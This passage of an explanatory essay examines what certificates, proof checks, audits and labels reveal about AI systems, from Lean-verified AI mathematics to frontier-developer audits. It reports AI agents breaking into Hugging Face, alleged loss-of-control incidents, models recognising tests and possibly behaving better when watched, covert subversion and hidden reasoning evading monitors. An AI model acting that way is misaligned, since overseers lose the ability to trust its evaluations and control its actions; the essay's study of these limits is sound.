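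They infer the first danger from how researchers describe certificates, and report no company that dropped its defences. The experiment with a "formally verified" robo-advisor also found no rise in trust, although bank customers may react differently from engineers choosing a defence.

They also go too far in concluding that a certificate gives no information about whether somebody has altered the input. Their argument shows that altered and unaltered pictures can both get certificates, but not that they get them equally often. Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of 1,000 pictures, and the software certifies 60 of the altered pictures and 810 of the 900 unaltered ones. Then 60 of the 870 certified pictures (7%) are altered, compared with 10% of all the pictures. The certificate is some evidence that a picture is unaltered, though far weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests. Cullen and colleagues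 accept that altered pictures may tend to get smaller certificates, but point out that no theory supports relying on this.

The case for certificates is that defences built against known attacks have repeatedly failed against new ones, while a certificate rules out every attack within its distance, including those nobody has invented yet. Cullen and colleagues agree, but they respond to the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that misleading presentation could cancel the gain. Developers could answer much of that complaint by publishing the distance, how they measured it and the network's accuracy. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access, but developers could still publish overall figures for a test set, since those don't reveal the safe distance around any particular picture.

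### When a proof checker accepts an AI's mathematics

AI systems also write mathematical proofs in the proof language Lean. The proof checker doesn't use any information about the system that wrote the proof, so it doesn't matter how large or unreliable that system is. An accepted proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement matches the headline claim.

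The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, word spread that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had proved problem 124 in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was important, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first check the formal statement. Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in that form. But Erdős had also asked a harder version in the original paper, which Aristotle's solution appeared not to address. Bloom compared the solved version to a competition problem and speculated that Erdős might have written it down wrongly. It was true that AI had solved an Erdős problem, but the harder version in the original paper was still open.

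Whether a proof settles the intended problem can depend on the meaning of a single word. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI agent that attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. These nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. Another problem, number 741, depends on the "density" of a set of whole numbers, meaning the share of numbers up to *n* that are in the set as *n* grows. That share may settle at one value or keep swinging between, say, 20% and 60%, so "density" can mean the settled value, the top of the swing or the bottom. The agent disproved the claim for the first meaning and proved it for the second, and the third is still open.

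Adamczewski and Bloom try to prevent such confusion in their test, which asks AI systems to prove or disprove 68 formal conjectures. Software translated 18 of them into Lean, and Bloom checked each translation against the original problem. A separate program accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the given Lean statement and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It also rejects proofs that rely on running compiled code. That precaution is sensible because Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in which compiled code and Lean's ordinary evaluator disagreed, so that anything could be "proved". Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

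### The written proof beside the Lean proof

A company may also publish a written proof with a Lean version, and readers may assume that the checker has confirmed the written proof. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. The result is that a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI described the accompanying Lean code as formalising the results in its paper.

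Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show with a school-level example why the two can differ. The claim is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factorises the expression as

> (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²

At *x* = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked for a Lean version of the false proof, ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. The claim is true and Lean has confirmed it, but the written proof is still wrong. Revising until Lean accepts the result pushes an AI system to replace a faulty argument rather than preserve it.

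Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. The Lean code also uses a different formula and a different argument for a bound on pressure. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The label "checked in Lean" is then true of the theorem, but the paper still needs human referees.

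Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This concerns the hardest possible texts, so it doesn't show how often a particular translation goes wrong. The two mismatches are better evidence of that, though they come from a single paper.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 had a Lean proof and 216 did not.

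Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument they all relied on, and revised another fourteen. These seventeen are 2.4% of the total, but the final share that needs correcting will probably be higher, since few people could have read many of the manuscripts in a day. Buzzard looked at thirty in his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

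OpenAI had warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought it should have announced the checked manuscripts first. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the work to be right or repairable, but worries about the majority that hasn't been checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

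When a model fails at most of the problems it attempts, even a low rate of false proofs can make a substantial share of its published results wrong. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If the model really solved 336 of them and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the other 3,664, about 36 of the 372 published results would be wrong, or nearly 10%. A Lean proof removes this problem, because a result that passes the checker is correct however many attempts failed. The description "AI solves hundreds of open problems" covers both checked and unchecked results, so a reader has to look up each manuscript to find out which kind it is.

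Readers can check even less of OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the theory mathematically sound. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders can't yet check the argument or the exact statement of the result.

### Guaranteed safe AI

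Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that advanced AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach.

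Certified robustness is a small version of the same idea, in which the "world" consists of the pictures near one photograph. For a more capable system, the most that a label could truthfully claim is something like this:

> In world model *M*, the chance that this system breaks specification *S* within a year is at most one in a million.

The chance of harm in the real world also depends on how good *M* is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that *M* leaves out something important, and that if it does, the yearly chance of harm is 10%. The overall yearly chance is then about 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, a thousand times the figure on the label. Improving the proof would barely change this, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from *M*. A reader who saw only "guaranteed safe" could not tell that the risk was this high.

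Critics focus on this weakness. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world. Supporters can answer that a world model can allow for many possibilities instead of being exact, and that a monitor can switch to a simple backup system when events fall outside the model. This approach works best where engineers already understand the surroundings well. It is least convincing for a general assistant with millions of users, because nobody has a mathematical description of how they will act on its advice.

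AI systems that write proofs, like the one that worked on Signal's code, could greatly reduce the work needed for the verifier's part, but people would still have to judge the world model and the specification.

In one set of tasks in the 2026 competition, for example, a network predicts settings for an electricity grid, and the tools must prove that its predictions never break the grid's limits on power balance, line load, generator output and voltage by more than a stated tolerance. The proof covers every pattern of demand close to one known pattern, and the proposers admit that the way they vary the demand doesn't exactly match physical laws. A truthful label would give the known pattern, how far demand may depart from it and the tolerance. A grid operator could then compare that range with actual demand, and would know to call in an engineer when demand went outside it.

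## What does it show that an AI system or its developer was audited or certified?

Most labels on AI products come from people who examined a company's procedures, read its paperwork, or tested a model for a few days or months, rather than from a formal proof. Their job is also harder than that of smart contract auditors. Anyone can usually read a live contract's code, which rarely changes, whereas a leading AI model is private and its developer keeps changing it.

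### A certificate for a company's procedures

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. To earn a certificate, a company has to write policies, put named people in charge of them, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It also has to choose safeguards from a list in the standard, explain any omissions, and review all this regularly. A certification firm then reads the documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that they follow the procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

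The certificate covers the company's management system. The certifiers don't measure how often a model gives wrong answers, and the company decides how much risk it will accept. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that answer questions about medicines. One accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, and the other accepts one in 100. Both write down their limit, measure their errors and act when errors exceed it. Both could earn the certificate, although users of the second chatbot may get 100 times as many wrong answers.

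The certificate is still useful to a business customer who wants to know that someone will deal with problems, because a company that has nobody responsible for risk, or keeps no record of complaints, should fail the audit. The customer should check the certificate's scope, since it may cover only one department or product.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate from the firm Schellman. The certificate doesn't apply to a particular model, so the many models Anthropic has released since then haven't made it obsolete. For the same reason, readers can't use it to judge whether today's Claude is safer than last year's.

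### The CE mark

The "CE" mark on a product sold in the European Union is the maker's declaration that the product meets the EU laws that apply to it. The EU's AI Act extends the mark to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, grading exams, deciding on loans and controlling borders, and systems in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts.

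For nearly all the sensitive purposes, the provider assesses its own system. It checks its quality procedures and technical documents against the Act's requirements on data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, then signs a declaration and attaches the mark. No outsider has to look at the system. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, where an independent organisation called a notified body must take part unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. For AI in regulated products, whether an outsider is involved depends on the existing law for each product.

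Readers can often tell from a CE marking which kind of check took place. When a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the letters. A hiring system marked "CE" without a number has passed only its provider's own assessment.

A self-assessment under the Act gives providers more reason to be honest than a trust seal that is easy to get, because authorities can demand the documents and fine a provider that broke the rules. But it doesn't show that anyone has tested the system independently, or that the system makes good decisions about a particular applicant.

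For now, a CE mark on a talking toy usually means that its maker declares compliance with laws such as those on toy safety and radio equipment. It doesn't show that the AI inside meets the AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

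A system can also change after the provider assesses it and still keep the mark. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. These can include changes in the answers of a system that keeps learning after its sale.

### Audits against a company's own plan

Governments have begun to ask the largest AI developers for outside audits, which will soon produce new labels. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary, one-page agreement.

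The accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of checking. The company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent "auditor or evaluator" assesses it, and a board committee oversees the results.

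The outside auditor's task is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to catch 90% of its agents' attempts to enter computers without permission. If agents make 200 attempts a year, about 20 will get past the monitor. An auditor who measured a 90% catch rate could truthfully report that the monitor was operating as intended.

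Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that each company's technology "will work as intended". Some extra confidence may be reasonable, but the auditor's finding would be about the company's controls, and a model can misbehave in ways that nobody designed a control to detect.

The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. It also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs the firm that certified Anthropic and would gain from stricter rules about who may audit, but nothing in the accord's four layers contradicts her. The administration's AI task force has since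 set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but a deadline alone won't settle what the auditor has to examine.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The annual audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines such a company as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

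The final text has several protections that the accord lacks:

- The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor must have people with technical expertise in the safety of such models, and must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.
- The auditor's report must describe the methods, the information reviewed, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law.
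- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so some of the incentive problem that affects trust seals remains. The developer may also restrict the auditor's note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

The audit covers the developer's compliance with one section of the law and its internal controls for complying. The auditor need only say whether the developer has "substantially complied". The section requires the developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous. A developer that sets them too high and then follows its plan can get a clean report.

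The earlier text also defines "catastrophic" narrowly. The term covers only a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. This definition would exclude a chatbot that harmed 5,000 people, one at a time, with bad medical advice, and a hiring system that rejected every applicant over 50.

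The audit could be more informative than it first appears, because the same section forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section, so the audit covers a developer's public claims about these risks. An auditor who took this duty seriously would examine the company's labels as well as its procedures.

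### What outside testers get to see

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing what the model can do and how it was tested. Many cards report tests by outsiders, for example of whether the model can break into computers or deceive its users. Illinois will require the largest developers to publish how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, which they may do in a system card.

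These tests examine the model itself, so they are more relevant to its users than a certificate for procedures. But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, explained in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published under its former name, that its tests are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to declare any system safe. So a mention of the Institute in a system card doesn't mean that it approved the model.

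An auditor's findings depend on how much access the developer gives. Traditionally, outsiders could only send a model questions and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need to examine a model's internal calculations, modify it and see how the developer built it. An auditor who can only ask questions may never think of the one that triggers a dangerous behaviour.

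OpenAI's recent experience shows how much access can vary. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, investigated with a researcher from another non-profit. They had two days at OpenAI at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

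On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, which it linked to the White House accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their tasks differ a great deal:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment (whether models do as they should) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
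| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, to help OpenAI find and fix faults |

Goodfire's task is closer to consulting than auditing, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its findings may be very useful, but if Goodfire helps to repair a model, another firm should judge the repair. Desai makes the same point about firms that help to design the controls they later review.

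OpenAI offers the assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This is much more than black-box access. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-level" access in September, and several researchers say the offer falls short of that. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

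Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Her comments appear in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Access to messages matters because employees often discuss a problem informally before anyone writes a report about it, so an assessor who sees only finished documents will tend to find problems the company already knows how to describe.

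*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the unusually clear terms that Apollo published for its work at OpenAI. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which must list the questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Such remarks are worth looking for because they may be the only sign of a finding that Apollo couldn't publish.

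### Why the results date quickly

A developer can change a model several times between audits. Suppose it releases a new version every six weeks and an auditor tests one version a year, on the day of its release. The tested version is then in use for 6 of the year's 52 weeks, or 12% of the time. With a test every quarter, tested versions are in use for 24 weeks, or 46% of the time. Desai reports that an American accountants' body now offers a combined check of a company's security and its AI agents, with new tests every quarter. This helps, but users in the example would still get an untested version more than half the time.

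An old result may still be informative if the new version is similar, but the user seldom knows how similar it is. A developer can also change the model's instructions, the tools it can use or the filters around it without changing the model itself. An agent that was harmless when it could only write text may be dangerous once it can send payments.

Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests and which came from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for a group of people. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

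Recognising a test isn't the same as behaving differently in it, but a model that did both could make a result very misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks of a certain kind. It recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but acts as usual in the other 20%. Testers would then measure

> 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%

The measured rate is a fifth of the true rate. A developer whose limit was 1% would release the model, and running more tests of the same kind would only increase confidence in the wrong number. Evaluations based on records of real use are harder for a model to detect, so Apollo has good reason to examine OpenAI's internal use as well as its tests.

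### Two claims that went further than the check

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' recorded interviews. In January 2021 it published a press release, *HireVue Leads the Industry with Commitment to Transparent and Ethical Use of AI in Hiring*, about an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing. According to the release, the audit concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

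The audit covered one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. Alex Engler, a policy researcher who read the report, wrote in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that the audit didn't examine the features critics had attacked, such as facial analysis. HireVue was dropping facial analysis, so the auditors had some reason to leave it out. But an applicant who read the press release would have taken "assessments" to mean all of them. HireVue also made people agree to restrictions on sharing the report before downloading it, which made the company's summary harder to correct.

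"As advertised" is also a weak standard, for the same reason as the accord's "as intended". A company that advertises little can easily meet it.

In the second case, a company's test results didn't support its marketing. IntelliVision sells face recognition software for products such as home security systems. It claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had no racial or gender bias, and had been trained on millions of faces. In its complaint *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp.* (2024), the FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for the first two claims. It alleged that the third was false because the training pictures showed about 100,000 people and the company had used software to make variations of those pictures.

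IntelliVision had also submitted its software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which compares face recognition programs from many companies. According to the FTC, IntelliVision's programs weren't among the 100 best in December 2023, and their error rates varied with a person's sex and region of birth. The company settled, so these remain allegations, but the Institute's results are public. A customer who knew only that a government laboratory had tested the software might have trusted it more, even though the results were a reason to doubt the marketing.

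### When verification weakens accountability

Companies often refuse outsiders access to their models to protect trade secrets, privacy or security. Some researchers hope to solve this with mathematics. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot answers 95% of banking questions correctly, and a bank wants to check this without seeing the model. The process might go like this:

1. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
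2. It runs the model on 1,000 questions.
3. It publishes a cryptographic proof that the model with this fingerprint gave 950 answers that match the answer key. The proof reveals nothing else about the model.
4. The bank's computer checks the proof.

The bank no longer has to trust the developer about the score. But the developer may have chosen easy questions or trained the model on them, and the answer key may contain mistakes. The bank's customers may also be talking to a different model from the one tested, unless the developer proves which model produced each answer.

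*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that gaps of this kind are systematic. Researchers have to simplify governance problems to treat them mathematically, and those who design such methods share unexamined assumptions. The resulting fallacies create loopholes that a dishonest developer can use, and people trust the process when they shouldn't. Accountability suffers because the developer can answer a complaint by pointing to a valid proof about something else. In the banking example, a customer who lost money through bad advice would be told that the 95% had been mathematically verified.

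Their argument is about what these methods leave out. It doesn't measure how many people trust them too much, and it applies most strongly where a proof replaces other checks. A bank that wrote its own 1,000 questions, kept them secret until the test and required proofs for later answers would close most of the loopholes in the example.

*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026), a paper that proposes standard machine-readable records of AI risks, argues for verification while accepting many of its limits. It distinguishes a record's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it, from its truthfulness. Cryptography can guarantee integrity, but truthfulness needs outside checking. Signed records still make deception riskier, because others can prove a false claim false instead of merely disputing it.

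IntelliVision's case supports this, although no cryptography was involved. The FTC could compare the company's claims with published results from a laboratory that the company didn't control. If IntelliVision had tested its software only in private, the FTC's accusation would have been harder to support. An outside check can therefore be valuable even when customers misunderstand it, if it leaves a detailed public record that others can use.

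Outside assessors can also find problems in time for the developer to fix them, and without them the developer would often assess itself in private. thezvi, who thinks OpenAI broke its promise of employee-level access, still welcomes the four agreements because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to accept them. Welcoming them seems right, as long as OpenAI doesn't overstate the assessors' work.

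### One sentence, read in six parts

Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models. One of them is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", where subversion means covertly working against the developers' intentions. Suppose that Apollo finds nothing to contradict this and that a later system card reports the result in an invented but typical sentence:

> Apollo Research assessed our models and found no attempts at subversion during internal use.

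The table compares this sentence with the six parts of a full claim.

| Part | What the sentence gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "Our models" | Which models, and which versions from training |
| Property | No attempts at subversion found during internal use | What counts as subversion, and what counts as internal use |
| Method | "Assessed" | How many records Apollo examined, how it chose them, and whether people or AI systems read them |
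| Version and date | Nothing | The period that the records cover, and any changes to the models since |
| Assumptions | Nothing | That OpenAI's records are complete, and that an attempt would be visible in them |
| Issuer | Apollo Research | That OpenAI wrote the summary, chose the assessor and could ask for redactions |

The property is not clearly defined. METR reported in August that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. If that counts as testing and not as internal use, the sentence might be true of a model that had broken into another company's computers. According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The sentence doesn't give the definitions needed to tell how many of those incidents would count against it.

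The assumption about visibility matters even more. Suppose the models made three attempts during the period, each with a 70% chance of leaving a trace that Apollo would notice. The chance of missing all three is 0.3³, or about 3%, so finding nothing would be good evidence that there was little to find. If the chance of noticing each attempt were only 20%, the chance of missing all three would be 0.8³, or 51%. Finding nothing would then be very weak evidence, but the system card's sentence would be the same.

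Another of Apollo's four claims concerns whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. A reader should check that result before relying on the first one, because the absence of known attempts would be much less reassuring if Apollo had found that a model could hide its reasoning, or had been unable to assess the question.

Apollo's full reports should fill in much of the table, because its terms require it to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. But they can't complete the row for version and date, because only OpenAI knows how much the model that customers use today differs from the ones Apollo examined.

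## How should a label on an AI system be worded and read?

Auditors could add most of the information missing from a sentence like "Apollo Research assessed our models", but this helps only if readers understand and use it. Researchers have tested different label wordings for prescription drugs, imaginary smart fridges and AI systems in a simulated market. A few specific facts sometimes improved people's choices, while a simple grade raised or lowered trust whether or not evidence supported it.

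### What people think approval means

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Most patients know only that it has approved a drug, so approval works much like a badge. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, asked American adults what they thought approval meant, and 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs (Henry, 2011, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*).

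Regulators can approve a drug because it lowers cholesterol, before anyone has shown that it prevents heart attacks. Researchers call cholesterol a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. An AI label has the same weakness when it uses a model's score on hacking questions as a stand-in for what criminals could do with the model.

In Schwartz and Woloshin's randomised online trial, 2,944 participants each read one of three explanations about a pair of cholesterol drugs (Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011). Brief explanations of the uncertainties helped people make better choices. Explanations that gave only the facts worked as well as those that also gave advice (Global Family Doctor, *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*). The choices were hypothetical,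 so patients with a real prescription might act differently. Still, the explanations were short enough for a television advertisement, which suggests that an AI label could correct a common misreading in a sentence or two.

### Grades with nothing behind them

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a traffic-light label with three grades. She showed 100 German speakers pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a green, yellow or red light and some with no label. Participants had read that the colour reflected how far a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI.

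Trust, acceptance and willingness to use a product all rose as its label went from red to yellow to green, and participants would pay more for a better colour. Advertising slogans made no difference. Products without a label were rated about the same as those with a yellow one.

Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random and set no thresholds for them, because she thinks objective criteria for such grades don't exist yet. Participants couldn't know this, so they had good reason to follow the colours. The experiment shows only that people follow a grade, and they would presumably follow a careless one just as readily. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to the colours in both directions, but Pfeuffer is cautious about this finding because ratings near the bottom of the scale may have distorted it.

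A single colour also has to combine several qualities. A product that scores 10 out of 10 on six criteria and 0 on safety averages 8.6, which would probably earn a green light. If the colour reflected the lowest score, the light would be red.

Pfeuffer treats the middling ratings of unlabelled products as a bias and calls for compulsory graded labels. But when label colours are assigned at random, a middling rating is a sensible guess for an unlabelled product. It becomes a mistake when sellers choose whether to display their grade, because those with a red label would leave it off. A missing grade should then lower a buyer's opinion of the product.

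### One fact about an AI system

A label can give a measured fact about only part of a system's quality, instead of a grade. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, with 330 participants and real payments. Each participant made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a skin mark looked cancerous. They could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

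Some participants learned nothing about the systems, while others saw an accuracy score for each one. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a real system might do well on a published test and badly in use. The meaning of a high score therefore depended on how many bad systems were in the market:

| Bad systems out of ten | Good systems with a high score | Bad systems with a high score | Chance that a high-scoring system answers correctly |
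|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 81% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 65% |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues assumed, from earlier studies, that people working alone get about 55% of such decisions right. On that assumption, a high score is a good reason to use a system in the first two markets but a poor one in the third, even though the scores mean the same thing in all three.

Showing the scores did not change how often people used the AI systems, but it steered them away from bad ones. In the market with three bad systems, participants who saw scores got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten than those who saw none. With six bad systems, the gain was about 0.8. With nine, it was too small to distinguish from chance. In the real AI market, nobody knows how common bad systems are, so buyers can't tell how much to rely on a good test score.

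One group in the worst market also saw a rating of each system's training data, which let them identify the only good system with certainty. They still handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, and each lost about five correct answers out of 30 as a result. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the system too little because of overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust.

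The simulated bad systems were unusually bad, answering only 15% of yes-or-no questions correctly when random guessing would get about 50%. Real weak systems are harder to notice, so the experiment may overstate how much people gain by avoiding them.

### Stating a limitation

Ventura and colleagues' experiment on skin lesions tested the opposite kind of wording, a plain statement of what can go wrong. Before the 418 participants evaluated any cases, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI system's answer about the same skin mark. Other groups saw examples of confident or uncertain answers, or no examples.

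The warning did not reliably change people's answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the researchers controlled for prior attitudes to AI. It shifted some judgements of individual cases, compared with the group that saw no examples, but not consistently. Participants' judgements did not become more accurate over the 15 cases.

The set of cases a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely trust in individual answers matched the system's performance, while the information given beforehand added about 3%. The information may have added little because the warning was general. People learned from it that altered photographs cause trouble, but not whether the photograph in front of them had been altered. A limitation that readers can compare with their own situation, such as "not tested on photographs taken in poor light", might be easier to use.

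### Levels of assurance for AI developers

Accountants have long graded how much confidence a check supports. They give "reasonable assurance" after a full audit of a company's accounts and "limited assurance" after a lighter review. Reasonable assurance is the stronger of the two, although "reasonable" sounds modest in everyday English.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar scale for audits of leading AI developers. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels:

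| Level | Time and rough cost | Main evidence | What the auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests from outside the model, and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Repeats of some company tests, internal records, interviews with staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and long-running concealment |
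| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to models, and a continuous view of training and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

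The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026 only level 1 was ready for use, and the paper forecast that level 2 would be ready by mid-year. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. Several of its contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that could gain from demand for longer audits.

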